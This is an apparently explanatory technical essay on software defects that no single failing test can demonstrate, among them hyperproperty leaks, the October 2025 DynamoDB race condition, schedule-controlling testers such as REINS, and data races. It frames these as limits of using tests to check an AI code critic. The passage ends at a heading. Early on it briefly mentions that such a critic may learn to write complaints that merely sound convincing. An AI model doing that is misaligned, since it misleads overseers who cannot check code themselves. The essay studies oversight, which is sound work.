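# Code defects that no concrete failing test can demonstrate

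## What a failing test proves and where it stops

A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the result the code should give. If they differ, the test fails, and the failure is good evidence of a defect because anyone can reproduce it. But some defects leave no such evidence. A program may go wrong only when two of its parts happen to run in a particular order. It may leak a secret that nobody could notice in one run but that becomes clear to someone who compares a thousand. It may follow its specification exactly when the specification is wrong. Or it may work correctly today but be so tangled that the next person to change it will break it.

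These limits matter most to people who cannot judge code for themselves. Suppose someone asks one AI system to write a program and a second, the critic, to look for faults in it. The critic returns a critique, which is a claim, from an AI or a human reviewer, that a piece of code has a particular defect. The person who receives it cannot tell from reading the code whether the claim is true, and the critic may be mistaken or may have learned to write complaints that merely sound convincing. One option is the test-only rule, which counts a critique only if it comes with a failing test. The rule's merits depend a good deal on what a failing test can prove.

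### Input, run and oracle

Suppose a function takes a year and returns the number of days in that year's February. The critic claims that the function gets century years wrong, and attaches a test that calls it with 1900 and checks that the result is 28. The person runs the test, the function returns 29, and the test fails.

The test consists of an input (1900), a run of the code, and something that specifies 28 as the correct result, which testers call the oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. They define an oracle as a function that takes what a tester did to a system and what the system did in response, and returns true (acceptable) or false. The function may be partial, meaning that it gives no verdict for some behaviour. They count as input anything outside the code that can affect the run,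 including settings, database contents and the state of attached devices. Testers who think they have fixed the input have usually fixed only what they typed in, and the rest causes some of the problems described below.

The failure is such good evidence mostly because it does not depend on the critic. The same test gives the same result whether it comes from a dishonest critic or an honest expert. The person judging it does not need to know how the function works, how the critic found the fault, or whether the critic understood it. They only have to agree that February 1900 had 28 days, which they can check in an almanac.

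A failing run proves only that the code and the oracle disagree. To say when that disagreement amounts to a defect, Barr and colleagues compare an oracle D with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle G, which is always right. They call D sound if everything it accepts is truly acceptable (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is truly acceptable (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). If the oracle is complete, whatever it rejects is wrong, so a failing test reveals a defect. Soundness matters for passing tests, because it means that whatever the oracle accepts is right. They add that an oracle cannot in general be both, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to certify a program by testing it. It is much less of a problem for someone trying to demonstrate a defect, who needs the oracle to be right about only one result on one input.

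The easiest oracle for a person who cannot read code is what Barr and colleagues call an implicit oracle, which relies on the fact that a crash or a buffer overflow (a write past the end of the memory set aside for it) is nearly always an error, whatever the program is for. An exception is a system whose purpose is to find crashes, where a crash may be the desired outcome. An earlier version of the program can serve as an oracle for behaviour that was not supposed to change, as can a second, independently written program for the same task. When nobody knows the right answer, testers can sometimes check a known relation between two answers, called a metamorphic relation. For example, few people can say what *e* to the power 0.3 is, but that number times *e* to the power −0.3 must be 1 (give or take rounding), so even without a table of correct values, a tester can detect errors in a program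 that computes such powers.

When all of this fails, a human has to act as the oracle, and humans make mistakes. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment with Daikon, a tool that infers likely rules about a program's variables from its runs. Someone then has to separate the true rules from the accidental ones, and people in that experiment misclassified half of the incorrect rules. The person who receives a failing test therefore still has to check the expected value, but that is a far smaller job than reading the code, at least when the value is something like 28.

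### Two things that people call a test

Here, a "failing test" is one fixed input, run in the ordinary way, that gives a definite wrong result every time. The February test is an example. The broader term "executable check" means any program that ends in pass or fail. Such a program may force the parts of the code under test to run in a certain order, run the code twice and compare the results, or run it ten thousand times and compute an average.

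Much disagreement about what testing can do comes from confusing failing tests with executable checks. Suppose a program has two threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time, and each adds one to a shared counter. To do this, a thread reads the counter, computes the new value and writes it back. If both threads read before either writes, the counter ends at 1 instead of 2. One engineer says that no test can demonstrate this fault, because she ran the program all afternoon and the counter always ended at 2. Another engineer writes a harness that pauses the first thread between its read and its write, and the counter ends at 1 every time. Both are right, because she was talking about failing tests and he wrote an executable check.

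The strict sense is worth keeping, even though the wide one catches more, because the virtues of the February test do not all carry over. Someone who sees the harness fail has to believe that the forced order could also occur in real use, and someone who sees a statistical check fail has to believe that its threshold is sensible. Statistical checks do have a respectable theory behind them. Barr and colleagues define a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict, and they point out that repeated sampling can raise confidence as high as one likes, provided that the oracle does noticeably better than a coin toss. But the person also has to trust that the oracle meets that condition.

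### What a single run can show

A trace is the record of one run of a program. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model a trace as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. They model a requirement on single runs as the set of traces that obey it. They then distinguish two kinds of requirement, and this is the distinction a tester needs.

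A safety property forbids some bad thing. Two processes must never be in a critical section (a stretch of code that only one process at a time may execute) together, for example, or a program must never finish with a wrong answer. If a trace breaks such a property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. Formally, P is a safety property if for every trace σ outside P there is a number i such that

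σ₁…σᵢ followed by β lies outside P, for every continuation β.

The first i states are enough evidence of the failure. This is why the February test works. Once the function has returned 29 instead of 28, no later event can change that.

A liveness property asks for some good thing to happen eventually. The standard example is guaranteed service, the requirement that every request eventually gets an answer. Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, write it as one short formula about single traces: at every moment, if there is a request, then at some later moment there is a response. Nothing about it involves comparing runs. And yet no finite run can break it. If a server has not answered after an hour, it may answer in the next minute. Alpern and Schneider make this the definition: P is a liveness property if every finite piece of a trace has some continuation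 that puts the whole in P. (They add a footnote from Cicero, "While there's life there's hope.")

Testers get around this by adding a deadline. "Every request eventually gets an answer" becomes "every request gets an answer within thirty seconds", which is a safety property because a request left unanswered after thirty seconds violates it. Usually nobody objects, since no user is content with "eventually". But the new requirement is stricter, so a server that answers in forty seconds fails the test even though it meets the original requirement. Whoever wrote the test chose the thirty seconds, and a critic who chooses a short enough deadline can make any server fail.

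There is a partial exception. If a program has no randomness or outside input and returns to exactly the same state it was in before, a finite record is enough to show that it will loop forever. A model checker, a tool that searches all possible runs of a mathematical model of a system, can return an endless path of this kind as a counterexample. But the evidence then depends on the argument that the same state always leads to the same future. Someone who was supposed to need no understanding of the program now has to follow that argument or trust the tool.

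Alpern and Schneider also prove that every requirement on single traces combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program finishes with the right answer" splits into "it never finishes with a wrong answer" and "it finishes". A tester can therefore tell in advance which part of such a requirement a finite run could break and which part will need a deadline.

### When no single run is at fault

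All of this supposes that a requirement judges runs one at a time. Some do not. Here is a program of four lines, with its middle two lines from Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*:

```
read h                  (the secret: 0 or 1)
if h = 0 then l := 1
else l := 0
print l                 (everyone can see this)
```

The program must print 0 or 1 without revealing anything about the secret h. It breaks this requirement, because anyone who sees a 1 knows that h is 0, and vice versa.

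No single run can demonstrate this leak. When h is 0, the four-line program prints 1, but so does a program that ignores h and always prints 1, and that program reveals nothing. When h is 1, the four-line program prints 0, as does a harmless program that always prints 0. An oracle that judges one run at a time must therefore either reject a program that has nothing wrong with it or accept both runs and miss the leak. Comparing the two runs reveals the leak, because everything public stayed the same, only the secret changed, and the output changed with it.

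Requirements of this sort are called hyperproperties, a term from Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. Each member set consists of all the runs of one permitted system, and a program satisfies the hyperproperty if the set of all its own runs is one of these members. The four-line program violates observational determinism, which requires that if two runs look alike at the start to someone who cannot see the secrets, they continue to look alike.

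Clarkson and Schneider give another, perhaps sharper, example of the same point. A system may output 0, 1, or the value of a secret bit, with the choice left open. It obeys the policy that the set of possible outputs does not depend on the secret, because both 0 and 1 are always possible. If it is replaced by a system that always outputs the secret bit, the policy no longer holds, even though every run of the new system is one the old system could have made. This cannot happen with an ordinary trace property, because if every run of a program satisfies the property, so does any selection of those runs.

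Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if at most k finite traces are enough to show any violation. Ordinary safety is the case k = 1, and the four-line program breaks a requirement with k = 2. For an example with larger k, suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to rebuild it, and must never give out all k shares across all of its runs. If it gives out a different share in each of k runs, it breaks this requirement, but any k − 1 of those runs together show no violation.

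Ordinary testing can check a k-safety requirement if k copies of the program run side by side and are treated as one larger program. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the original program meets the k-safety requirement exactly when the larger one meets a certain ordinary safety property. For the four-line program, this means running two copies, one with h = 0 and one with h = 1, and adding a last line that reports a failure if they print different values. This is a good executable check, since it fails every time and a person can see roughly why it should. It is not a failing test in the strict sense, because no single ordinary run of the program gives a wrong result. Everything that is not secret must also be the same for both copies. If the program also printed the time of day, for example, the copies could print different values for a reason unrelated to h.

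For some other hyperproperties, even a finite set of runs cannot prove a violation. Suppose a system's mean response time, over all its runs, must be at most one second, and a tester observes a thousand runs that each have a mean of three seconds. Strictly, this does not show that the system has broken the requirement, because it may have another, unobserved run with enough quick responses to bring the overall mean below one second. Clarkson and Schneider class this requirement as hyperliveness, the counterpart of liveness for sets of runs. Any finite collection of finite runs that a tester has seen can be extended to a larger collection that meets the requirement. In practice, a thousand slow runs picked at random would persuade most people that the system breaks the requirement, but that conclusion is statistical and depends on an assumption about how the runs were picked.

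As with liveness, one can substitute a different requirement, here a cap on the maximum response time in each run. This is an ordinary safety property, so a single slow response violates it. But a system that is slow once a year would fail this requirement even if it comfortably met the one on average response time.

Tests also cannot demonstrate violations of some security policies, for the related reason that these policies require certain runs to exist. Generalized noninterference, for example, requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of the first with the public behaviour of the second. Failing to find that third run does not prove that it doesn't exist. Such policies can be checked by proof instead. Clarkson and colleagues built a prototype model checker that handles this policy and others, but they say the method is impractical for real programs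 because the computation it needs grows exponentially with program size.

### Five reasons why a failing test may be unavailable

Given this theory, we can list the ways a real defect can escape a failing test in the strict sense. One defect may fall under several.

1. The schedule decides. The schedule is the order in which the steps of concurrent threads or processes happen to run, and a race condition is a defect whose effect depends on that order or on timing. In the terms of Barr and colleagues the schedule is part of the input, but it is a part that the tester does not normally choose. The shared counter ends at 2 all afternoon and at 1 on some night in production.

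2. Several runs must be compared. This is the situation of the four-line program. It also covers leaks that never reach the output: Clarkson and colleagues give a loop that counts a secret number down to zero and prints nothing, so that only the running time betrays how large the number was.

3. Only a distribution is wrong. Go back to the system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, and suppose that it picks among the three with equal chances. Either output can appear whatever the secret is, so no particular output is an error, and no particular pair of outputs is one either. But the output matches the secret two times in three, and someone who watches for long enough will learn the bit. The same goes for a system whose average response is too slow although each single response is tolerable.

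4. No agreed right answer exists. Here the input and the run are available and the oracle is missing. The specification may not cover the case, or it may cover it wrongly, so that the code passes every test that anyone derives from it. Deadlines belong here as well, when nobody has ever said how long is too long. A critic can always supply an expected value of its own, but then the dispute is about the expected value, and running the test does nothing to settle it.

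5. Present behaviour is not at fault. Suppose a shop's billing program has the tax rate typed into it in eleven separate places. Every invoice is correct. When the rate changes, somebody will update ten of them. This is a maintainability defect, a fault that makes code harder to understand or change without altering what it does now. A test written today has nothing to fail on, however many times it runs the program and however carefully it controls the order of the steps.

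## The race condition behind the DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Late in the evening of 19 October 2025, customers in Amazon's Northern Virginia region could no longer open connections to DynamoDB, the company's database service. A race condition had emptied the service's record in DNS, the directory that turns names into network addresses, so programs that looked up DynamoDB got no address. Amazon's engineers restored the record in under three hours, but the resulting problems, including a collapse in the system that manages Amazon's rental servers, lasted until the next afternoon.

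The failure required a particular schedule of concurrent operations, which an ordinary test does not control. The input was not unusual, and a tester could easily have recognized the failure, because the record of a running service should never be empty.

### How the record came to be empty

Most of this account comes from the *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*, published by Amazon Web Services (AWS). A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers, the machines that spread incoming requests over DynamoDB's servers. It periodically writes a plan that lists which load balancers should receive traffic and how much each should get. Other programs, called Enactors, carry out the plans by changing records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors do the same work in separate locations, so that losing one does no harm.

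Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the service's endpoints (the names customers use to reach the service) one at a time. If another Enactor is updating the same endpoint, it waits and tries again. When it finishes, it runs a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it just applied.

Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, provides a machine-made transcript of a talk in which Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained what caused the delay. Each endpoint has a lock, and normally the Enactors lose the contest for it about equally often. This time one Enactor lost several times in a row and fell far behind. With the made-up plan numbers from Howard's slides, the failure goes like this:

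1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in force. It is.
2. A keeps losing the lock. Meanwhile the Planner writes dozens of newer plans.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 145, checks it and applies it to every endpoint.
4. B starts its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 145.
5. A gets the lock and applies plan 110, which overwrites plan 145. The check from step 1 is out of date by now, and A does not repeat it.
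6. B's clean-up deletes plan 110. Since plan 110 is now the plan in force, the record loses all its addresses.

Moving a single step is enough to prevent this. If A applies plan 110 before B applies plan 145, B overwrites the old plan and later deletes it when it is no longer in use. If A makes its check after step 3, it compares 110 with 145 and drops the old plan. Each write to Route 53 was a transaction, so the Enactors never left a record half written, but B could still apply a newer plan between A's check and A's write.

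(AWS's summary describes two Enactors. In Howard's telling there was a third, which was installing plan 146 at the time, but two are enough to produce the failure.)

A second fault prevented the next plan from repairing the record. According to Howard, every update also writes a rollback record that points to the plan previously in force, and both changes go into one transaction. In this case the previous plan no longer existed, and the code could not handle a missing plan, so no Enactor could install anything until human operators intervened.

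The second fault does not seem to depend on timing. By Howard's description, an Enactor asked to install a new plan will fail if the plan in force is missing. A test that sets up this state and requests a new plan would be a failing test in the strict sense, and a critic could have written it before the outage. The critic would have had to think of that state first, and then persuade somebody that the system could get into it.

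### How many runs it takes to meet a rare schedule

Suppose a tester starts a Planner and two Enactors, lets them work through fifty plans, and checks throughout that the record is not empty. Let p be the chance that a run happens to hit the bad order. If the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in all of N runs is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

If each run independently has a small probability p of showing the failure, the chance that N runs all miss it is about e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so a tester needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If p is one in a million, that means three million runs, which take nearly a year at ten seconds each. Howard said that a unit test might run a million times without showing the sequence. With the same p, a million runs would miss it 37% of the time.

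A system in constant use accumulates runs much faster. If it performs the risky step every three seconds, an order of events with a one-in-a-million chance will occur about once every five weeks.

The calculation also overestimates the tester's chance of finding the race, because it takes p to be the same in the laboratory as in production. Howard remarked that the race would never have come to light if the Planner had not generated so many plans. On a test machine with few plans and little competition for the locks, p may be practically zero. When N runs all pass, the tester can conclude little more than that p is below 3/N (with 95% confidence) on that machine under that load.

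Even when the failure appears, people may dismiss it. Howard described an engineer who sees a test fail, presses retry, sees it pass, and blames the first result on a timeout. A person applying the test-only rule would be in a similar position. If a critic says that the Enactors have a race and attaches an ordinary test, and the test passes when the person runs it, the person would have to reject a correct critique.

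A tester can try to make p larger. In *Black-Box Bug-Amplification for Multithreaded Software*, Weiss, Amram and colleagues (2025) did this without controlling the schedule. They ran 17 small concurrency bugs under many different settings, such as workloads and nominal delays, and trained a statistical model to predict which settings would make each failure more frequent. The best version of the method often raised the failure rate about tenfold compared with settings picked at random, which cuts the number of runs needed by the same factor. This is a real help when p is one in a thousand, but when p is one in a million the tester still has to do 300,000 runs.

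### Taking control of the schedule

The stronger reply is that a test can force the bad order. A harness for the DynamoDB race could hold A just after its check, let the Planner and B run until B's clean-up has begun, release A for a single write, and then let B continue. The record would end up empty every time. Like the harness for the shared counter, this is an executable check.

Deterministic simulation goes further by controlling all of the program's timing. The program runs against a simulated clock, and the simulator decides which part acts next. Weiss and colleagues built a small version for their 17 bugs. Each simulated thread specifies how long it will sleep, and the simulator moves the clock forward to the next thread due to wake, without any real waiting. They also add random noise to the delays. If that noise comes from a random number generator with a known starting value, or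 seed, anyone with the seed can repeat the run exactly.

This is easy when the critic can specify which order is bad. If it can only flag a possible race, the harness has to search the possible schedules. A program with n threads that take k steps in total has roughly n^k schedules, which is about 10^30 for two threads and a hundred steps.

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to search this space with a guarantee. It defines the depth d of a concurrency bug as the smallest number of ordering constraints sufficient to trigger it, where an ordering constraint requires one particular instruction to run before another. If a thread uses an object before another thread has created it, the bug has depth 1. The common deadlock in which two threads each hold a lock that the other is waiting for has depth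 2. For the DynamoDB race, suppose that A already has plan 110 and B has plan 145. Then A's check must come before B's write, B's write before A's write, and A's write before B's deletion, so the race has depth 3.

Tossing a coin at each step to decide who goes next works badly even for depth 1. If the bug appears only when one thread completes thirty steps before the other takes its first, the coin has to come up heads thirty times in a row, which is a chance of one in a billion. Burckhardt and colleagues use randomness much more sparingly. Their method, probabilistic concurrency testing, gives each thread a random priority at the start and always runs the highest-priority thread that is able to run. It also picks d − 1 random moments in the run, and at each of them it drops the thread then running to a very low priority. They prove that a single run finds any given bug of depth d with a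 probability of at least

1 / (n · k^(d−1)).

Roughly, the factor n arises because the thread that needs to be slow must get the lowest priority. Each constraint after the first needs a priority change at the right one of k steps, which contributes another factor of k.

With two threads, a hundred steps and a depth of 3, the bound is 1/(2 × 100²), or 1 in 20,000. By the 3/p rule, about 60,000 runs give a 95% chance of finding the bug, which takes about 17 hours at one second per run. Unlike the p of an ordinary test, this probability does not depend on how busy the machine is. A long series of passes is therefore evidence that such a bug is absent, because any given bug of depth 3 or less that this input can trigger had at most a 5% chance of being missed in all 60,000 runs.

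The bound falls quickly as programs grow. With a million steps instead of a hundred, it is 1 in 2 trillion. Burckhardt and colleagues therefore count only the steps at which threads synchronise. They also report that real bugs usually turn up more often than the bound implies, because a priority change anywhere in a range of steps may trigger the bug, or the faulty code may run many times in one test. They found a previously unknown bug in Mozilla's browser and another in Internet Explorer. Their method is for threads within one program, while the Enactors are separate programs on separate machines. Kulahcioglu Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues (2018) seek the same kind of guarantee for distributed systems in *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*.

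### Most known concurrency bugs need only a few steps in the right order

The method is only useful if real bugs have small depths. The standard evidence that they do is *Learning from Mistakes* (2008), a study by Lu, Park and colleagues of 105 concurrency bugs in the database MySQL, the web server Apache, the Mozilla browser suite and the office suite OpenOffice. For 96% of the bugs, forcing a certain order between two threads guarantees the failure, given the right input. For 92%, forcing an order among at most four memory accesses is enough.

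Lu and colleagues found their bugs by searching bug databases for words such as "race" and "deadlock" and keeping reports that clearly described the cause and the fix. They warn against generalising beyond the four applications. This selection method also probably makes the numbers look better than they should. Fewer people work out what happened when a bug takes five threads and a dozen steps, so it is less likely to get a report with a clear explanation.

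*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a similar study of 200 bugs in the core of the Linux operating system. Again, nearly all (98.5%) need at most two threads. But even a harness that controls every thread perfectly would miss many of them. Of the 200 bugs, 27.5% appear only if a specific hardware interrupt arrives, which is a signal from a device that makes the processor stop its current task. And 45% cannot appear in the virtual machines typically used by Syzbot, the leading automatic tester for Linux, because they depend on hardware or settings that those machines lack.

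Gong and colleagues could determine how 85 of the bugs were found. People found 65.9% of them by hand, and automated tools found the rest. The researchers do not report how many of those people could have attached a test that failed on demand.

### What an AI system adds to the scheduler

Probabilistic testing spreads its effort over the whole program because it has no information about which steps matter. A language model that has read the code may identify those steps, though it may also be wrong. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) combines the two approaches. The system first runs the program and records which threads touch which shared variables. An AI agent then reads the relevant code, hypothesizes a bug, and turns the hypothesis into a short list of events that must happen in a given order, sometimes with a condition on a variable. A scheduler holds threads back to enforce that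 order and makes all other choices at random. If the program crashes, hangs or fails a built-in check, the system saves the complete schedule so that anyone can replay it.

One of the bugs it found, in Firefox's JavaScript engine, SpiderMonkey, partly resembles the DynamoDB race. The engine keeps a list of compiled code blocks and a flag that should be true whenever the list isn't empty. One thread removes the last block and sees that none are left, but before it sets the flag to false, another thread adds a block and sets the flag to true. The first thread then writes its outdated "false", and the next out-of-bounds memory access crashes the program instead of raising an ordinary error. The agent's first attempt enforced only the order of the two writes. Every run followed that order, but none crashed, because the second thread soon added another block, which set the flag back to true before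 anything read it. The agent worked this out, wrote a plan that put four events in order, and got the crash.

Zhang and colleagues compared REINS with five other schedulers, giving each five hours per program. On 52 mostly small programs with one known bug each, REINS found 48 bugs and the others found between 35 and 47. REINS usually needed far fewer runs, but it took a hundred to a thousand times longer because the agent's reasoning takes most of the time. The larger trial used 75 programs with a total of 1,500 artificial bugs. REINS found 769, the best of the others found 731, and probabilistic concurrency testing found 413 or 489, depending on its depth setting. A plain random scheduler found 439, so the guarantee of probabilistic concurrency testing made little difference on programs of that size. No system found much more than half of the bugs, partly because Zhang and colleagues ran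 each program on a single input, and some bugs appear only with the benchmark's other inputs.

The 5% lead over the best rival comes from a single run of each system, so I wouldn't put much weight on it. I find the new bugs more convincing than the benchmark result.

 Running on two Mozilla projects, REINS found six bugs that nobody had reported before, and Mozilla's developers have confirmed and fixed three of them.

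A closer look at five versions of the video encoder x264 gives a more useful number for judging an AI critic. The agent proposed 453 hypotheses, and the system tried to trigger the suspected bug for 159 of them. Only 17.6% of those attempts triggered anything. Without the controlled runs, a person reading the 159 hypotheses, each with a plausible explanation, could not easily have picked out the good ones. Some of the others may still have been right, since the bug may have needed an input that the test did not supply.

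The current version of REINS would not have caught the DynamoDB race. It handles threads that share memory in C and C++ programs, and it detects only crashes, hangs and failed checks. An empty DNS record does not count as any of these unless someone has written a check for it.

### Reconstructions of the outage in model checkers

A model checker tries every order that its model allows, so its result does not depend on p. At least two engineers outside the DynamoDB team published models of the race within weeks of the outage.

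Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, modelled the system in Spin with one Planner and two Enactors. He used Spin to check whether the DNS record stays valid even when an older plan has replaced a newer one. Spin found a counterexample after storing about 23,000 states. The faster Enactor applies plan 4 and starts cleaning up, the slower one then applies plan 3, and the faster one resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3. Younas then checked a more direct requirement, that a deleted plan is never in force, and got essentially the same counterexample. He fixed the race in the model by making the problematic steps atomic, so that nothing else can happen between them. He acknowledges that he knew what to look for and had to guess at Amazon's internal design.

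*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a translation of that model into TLA+, a language for specifying systems. ChatGPT wrote the first draft, which treated everything an Enactor does as a single atomic action, so the race could not occur. The race appeared once the modeller split the action into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. A model checker tries every order of the steps it is given, so it will miss a race that happens inside one of them. Someone who receives a clean result from a critic would need to know how finely the critic had divided the steps.

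In Kazuya's transcript, Howard says that his team at Amazon had formal models of many other parts of DynamoDB but had none of the DNS system until after the outage, when they built one in TLA+. The model showed that the original design was correct. The code had drifted from that design in small details over the years, so a model made at the start would not necessarily have helped.

The team then gave the model and the production code to Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, and asked where the two differed. Some of the differences it reported were only simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race. The engineers could act on the AI system's critique because they were able to tell which were which. After changing the code, they repeated the comparison, and Howard says this gave them the confidence to switch the automation back on, which they had done in every region by 28 October.

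### What the critic and the overseer still have to supply

To turn a race into a repeatable check, a critic has to control everything that affects the timing. This takes a few lines of code for two threads and a counter, but for the Enactors it means controlling three programs on separate machines, the waiting times between their attempts, and locks that expire after a certain time. The locks are DNS records in Route 53, so the harness also needs a stand-in that behaves like Route 53. Weiss and colleagues note that the existing tools for exploring schedules have to modify the program or its compiled code and do not scale well to large programs.

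The overseer has to decide whether the forced order is possible in real use, and whether it is likely. A general-purpose scheduler that only chooses among threads ready to run gives good evidence that an order is possible, because operating systems seldom guarantee how fast a thread will run. An overseer can have an expert vet such a tool once and then rely on it for many critiques. A harness that the critic wrote for a single critique deserves more suspicion, because it may skip a lock or delay a program so long that a time limit would have expired in real use, and a person who cannot read code will not notice.

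It is harder to settle whether the order is likely, and experts can get it wrong. The DynamoDB engineers knew that a delayed Enactor might install a slightly older plan, and had concluded that this was harmless because a newer plan would soon replace it. According to Howard, the plan that A installed was much older than any they had considered. If, in September 2025, a critic had shown them a harness that held one Enactor back for dozens of plans, they might reasonably have answered that such a long delay does not happen.

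## Data races that every test run survives

A harness can force the DynamoDB race because at least one order of the steps ends in an empty record. Some faults in concurrent programs have no order that fails, at least until someone recompiles the program with a different compiler. These faults are data races, which are different from race conditions.

A data race is a property of a program's source code, unlike a race condition, which concerns what the program does. A program has a data race when two threads can access the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing in the program makes one access wait for the other. Adve and Boehm (2012) give a precise definition in *You Don't Know Jack about Shared Variables or Memory Models*. They imagine that the threads take turns, one step at a time, and count two such accesses as a data race if some order of turns puts one immediately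 after the other. Operations on locks do not count, and neither do accesses to variables that the programmer has declared safe to share between threads, which C and C++ call atomic.

A program can have either fault without the other. Declaring the shared counter atomic removes the data race, but if each thread still reads the counter in one step and writes it back in another, both can read 0 and write 1. The SpiderMonkey crash was of this kind. In the code that Zhang and colleagues print, a lock protects the list of code blocks and the flag is atomic. No failing test can show the opposite case, a data race in a program that gives the right answer every time.

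### What a compiler may do with a data race

Since 2011, the C and C++ standards have classed data races as "undefined behavior", which means that they set no requirements on what a program containing one will do. If a program has no data races, the standards guarantee that its threads will behave as if they took turns. These rules let a compiler optimise each thread almost as if it ran alone, because the compiler may assume that no other thread is changing an ordinary variable at the same time.

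In an example from Adve and Boehm, one thread prepares a value and sets a flag, and another waits for the flag:

```
thread 1:   x = 42;
            done = true;

thread 2:   while (!done) {}      (wait)
            print x;
```

A compiler that translates this literally produces a program that rereads `done` on every pass through the loop. On a processor that makes writes visible to other threads in order, that program always prints 42. Controlling the schedule does not help the tester, because every schedule that lets both threads run prints 42.

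Then someone upgrades the compiler or turns on stronger optimisation. Nothing inside the loop changes `done`, so the new compiler reads it only once:

```
tmp = done;
while (!tmp) {}
```

If thread 1 has not set the flag by the time thread 2 reads it, thread 2 now loops forever. The source code has not changed, and the compiler has followed the standard. Declaring `done` atomic fixes the bug.

Running the program on a different processor can also break it. Adve and Boehm point out that ARM chips, the kind in most phones, may let other threads see the write to `done` before the write to `x`, so thread 2 leaves the loop and prints the old value of `x`. They expect this to happen very rarely, and tests may well miss it.

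A test runs the compiled program, while the defect is in the source. A contributor to the mailing list of GCC (2011), a widely used compiler, explained that a compiler may produce machine code in which one thread reads memory while another writes to it, if this is known to be harmless on the target processor. A programmer who writes the same thing in C++ gets undefined behaviour.

A data race can have consequences that are hard to guess from the code. Boehm's *Why Undefined Semantics for C++ Data Races?* describes a program that copies a shared variable `x` into a private variable `i`, checks that `i` is less than 2, does some other work, and then uses `i` to pick an entry from a table of addresses to jump to. The private copy may not protect the program, because a compiler that runs short of registers may discard `i` and reread `x`. The compiler may also omit the check on the size of the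 table, since the program has already established that `i` is less than 2. If another thread sets `x` to 5 in the meantime, the program reads past the end of the table and jumps to whatever address it finds there. Boehm conceded that it seemed difficult to get existing compilers to do this, but he thought compiler writers would refuse to promise that it could not happen.

### How a detector finds a race when the output is right

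A race detector checks whether memory accesses have a guaranteed order, using a relation called happens-before. WG21, the C++ standards committee, explains that one step happens before another if a single thread carries them out in that order, or if some communication between two threads enforces the order. If one thread writes to a variable and releases a lock, and a second thread then takes the lock and reads the variable, the write happens before the read. If A happens before B and B happens before C, then A happens before C. Two accesses to the same variable race if at least one is a write and neither happens before the other.

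The happens-before order has little to do with clock time. In the flag example, thread 2 might read `done` a second after thread 1 set it, but neither step happens before the other because no lock or atomic variable connects them.

ThreadSanitizer, a widely used detector, adds instructions to a program that record each access to shared memory and each use of a lock. For each thread, it keeps a list called a vector clock, which records the latest step of every other thread that synchronization guarantees has already happened. When a thread releases a lock, the detector saves a copy of that thread's clock with the lock, then uses it to update the clock of the next thread to take the lock. Suppose thread 1 sets `done` at its step 5, but thread 2's clock lists only step 3 for thread 1. When thread 2 reads `done`, the detector compares the two numbers and reports a race, even though thread 2 read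 the right value.

According to *A Study of Real-World Data Races in Golang* (Chabbi, 2022), a race detector's report gives the memory address, the type of each access (read or write), and the function calls that led to it. Running the detector is an executable check but not a failing test, since the program's result was correct. The oracle is the language's rule about shared memory, so the person judging the report needs no expected value from the critic, but they have to trust the detector. An expert can vet it once, as with a general-purpose scheduler.

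A clean run is much weaker evidence than a reported race. The detector only checks accesses that the program makes, so it misses races in code that no test reaches. It can also miss a race in code that did run. Suppose thread 1 writes `x` and then takes and releases a lock for an unrelated purpose, while thread 2 takes and releases the same lock and then reads `x`. If thread 1 gets the lock first, the lock orders the write before the read, and the detector reports nothing. If thread 2 gets it first, nothing orders the two accesses, and the detector reports a race. Even so, the detector can find a race without the exact timing that produces wrong output, which an ordinary test needs.

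### Two thousand races at Uber

Chabbi's study covers Uber's search for data races in nearly all its code written in Go, a language that makes it very easy to start concurrent tasks. The company ran Go's built-in detector, which relies on ThreadSanitizer, with more than 100,000 unit tests for 46 million lines of code. In about six months it found over 2,000 data races, roughly one for every 23,000 lines, and 210 developers fixed more than 1,000 of them. About five more appeared every day in new code. Data races had repeatedly brought down services that customers depend on, sometimes for hours.

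*DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a common pattern from the same company. A function starts one task in the background, runs a second itself, and records the outcome of both in a single variable, `err`. If both tasks succeed, both write "no error", and the order makes no difference. But if the second task fails, the background task can write "no error" over the failure before the function checks it. A test in which both tasks succeed passes every time, while the detector reports the two writes. Changing `=` to `:=` in one place fixes the race by giving the background task its own variable. A patient critic could also build a failing harness in this case by making the second task fail and forcing the order, but the detector makes that unnecessary.

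At first, Uber did not let race reports block code changes. Chabbi explains that the detector might miss a race when a programmer submits it and find it later, during tests of someone else's unrelated change. The detector also makes a typical program 2 to 20 times slower. Uber therefore ran it separately and filed the races it found as bug reports. By 2025 Uber had found over 8,000 races in three years, and Behrang and colleagues report that the company had recently begun to block changes when the detector reported a new race. Uber accepted that this would sometimes delay a change that merely triggered an old race.

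### Are some data races harmless?

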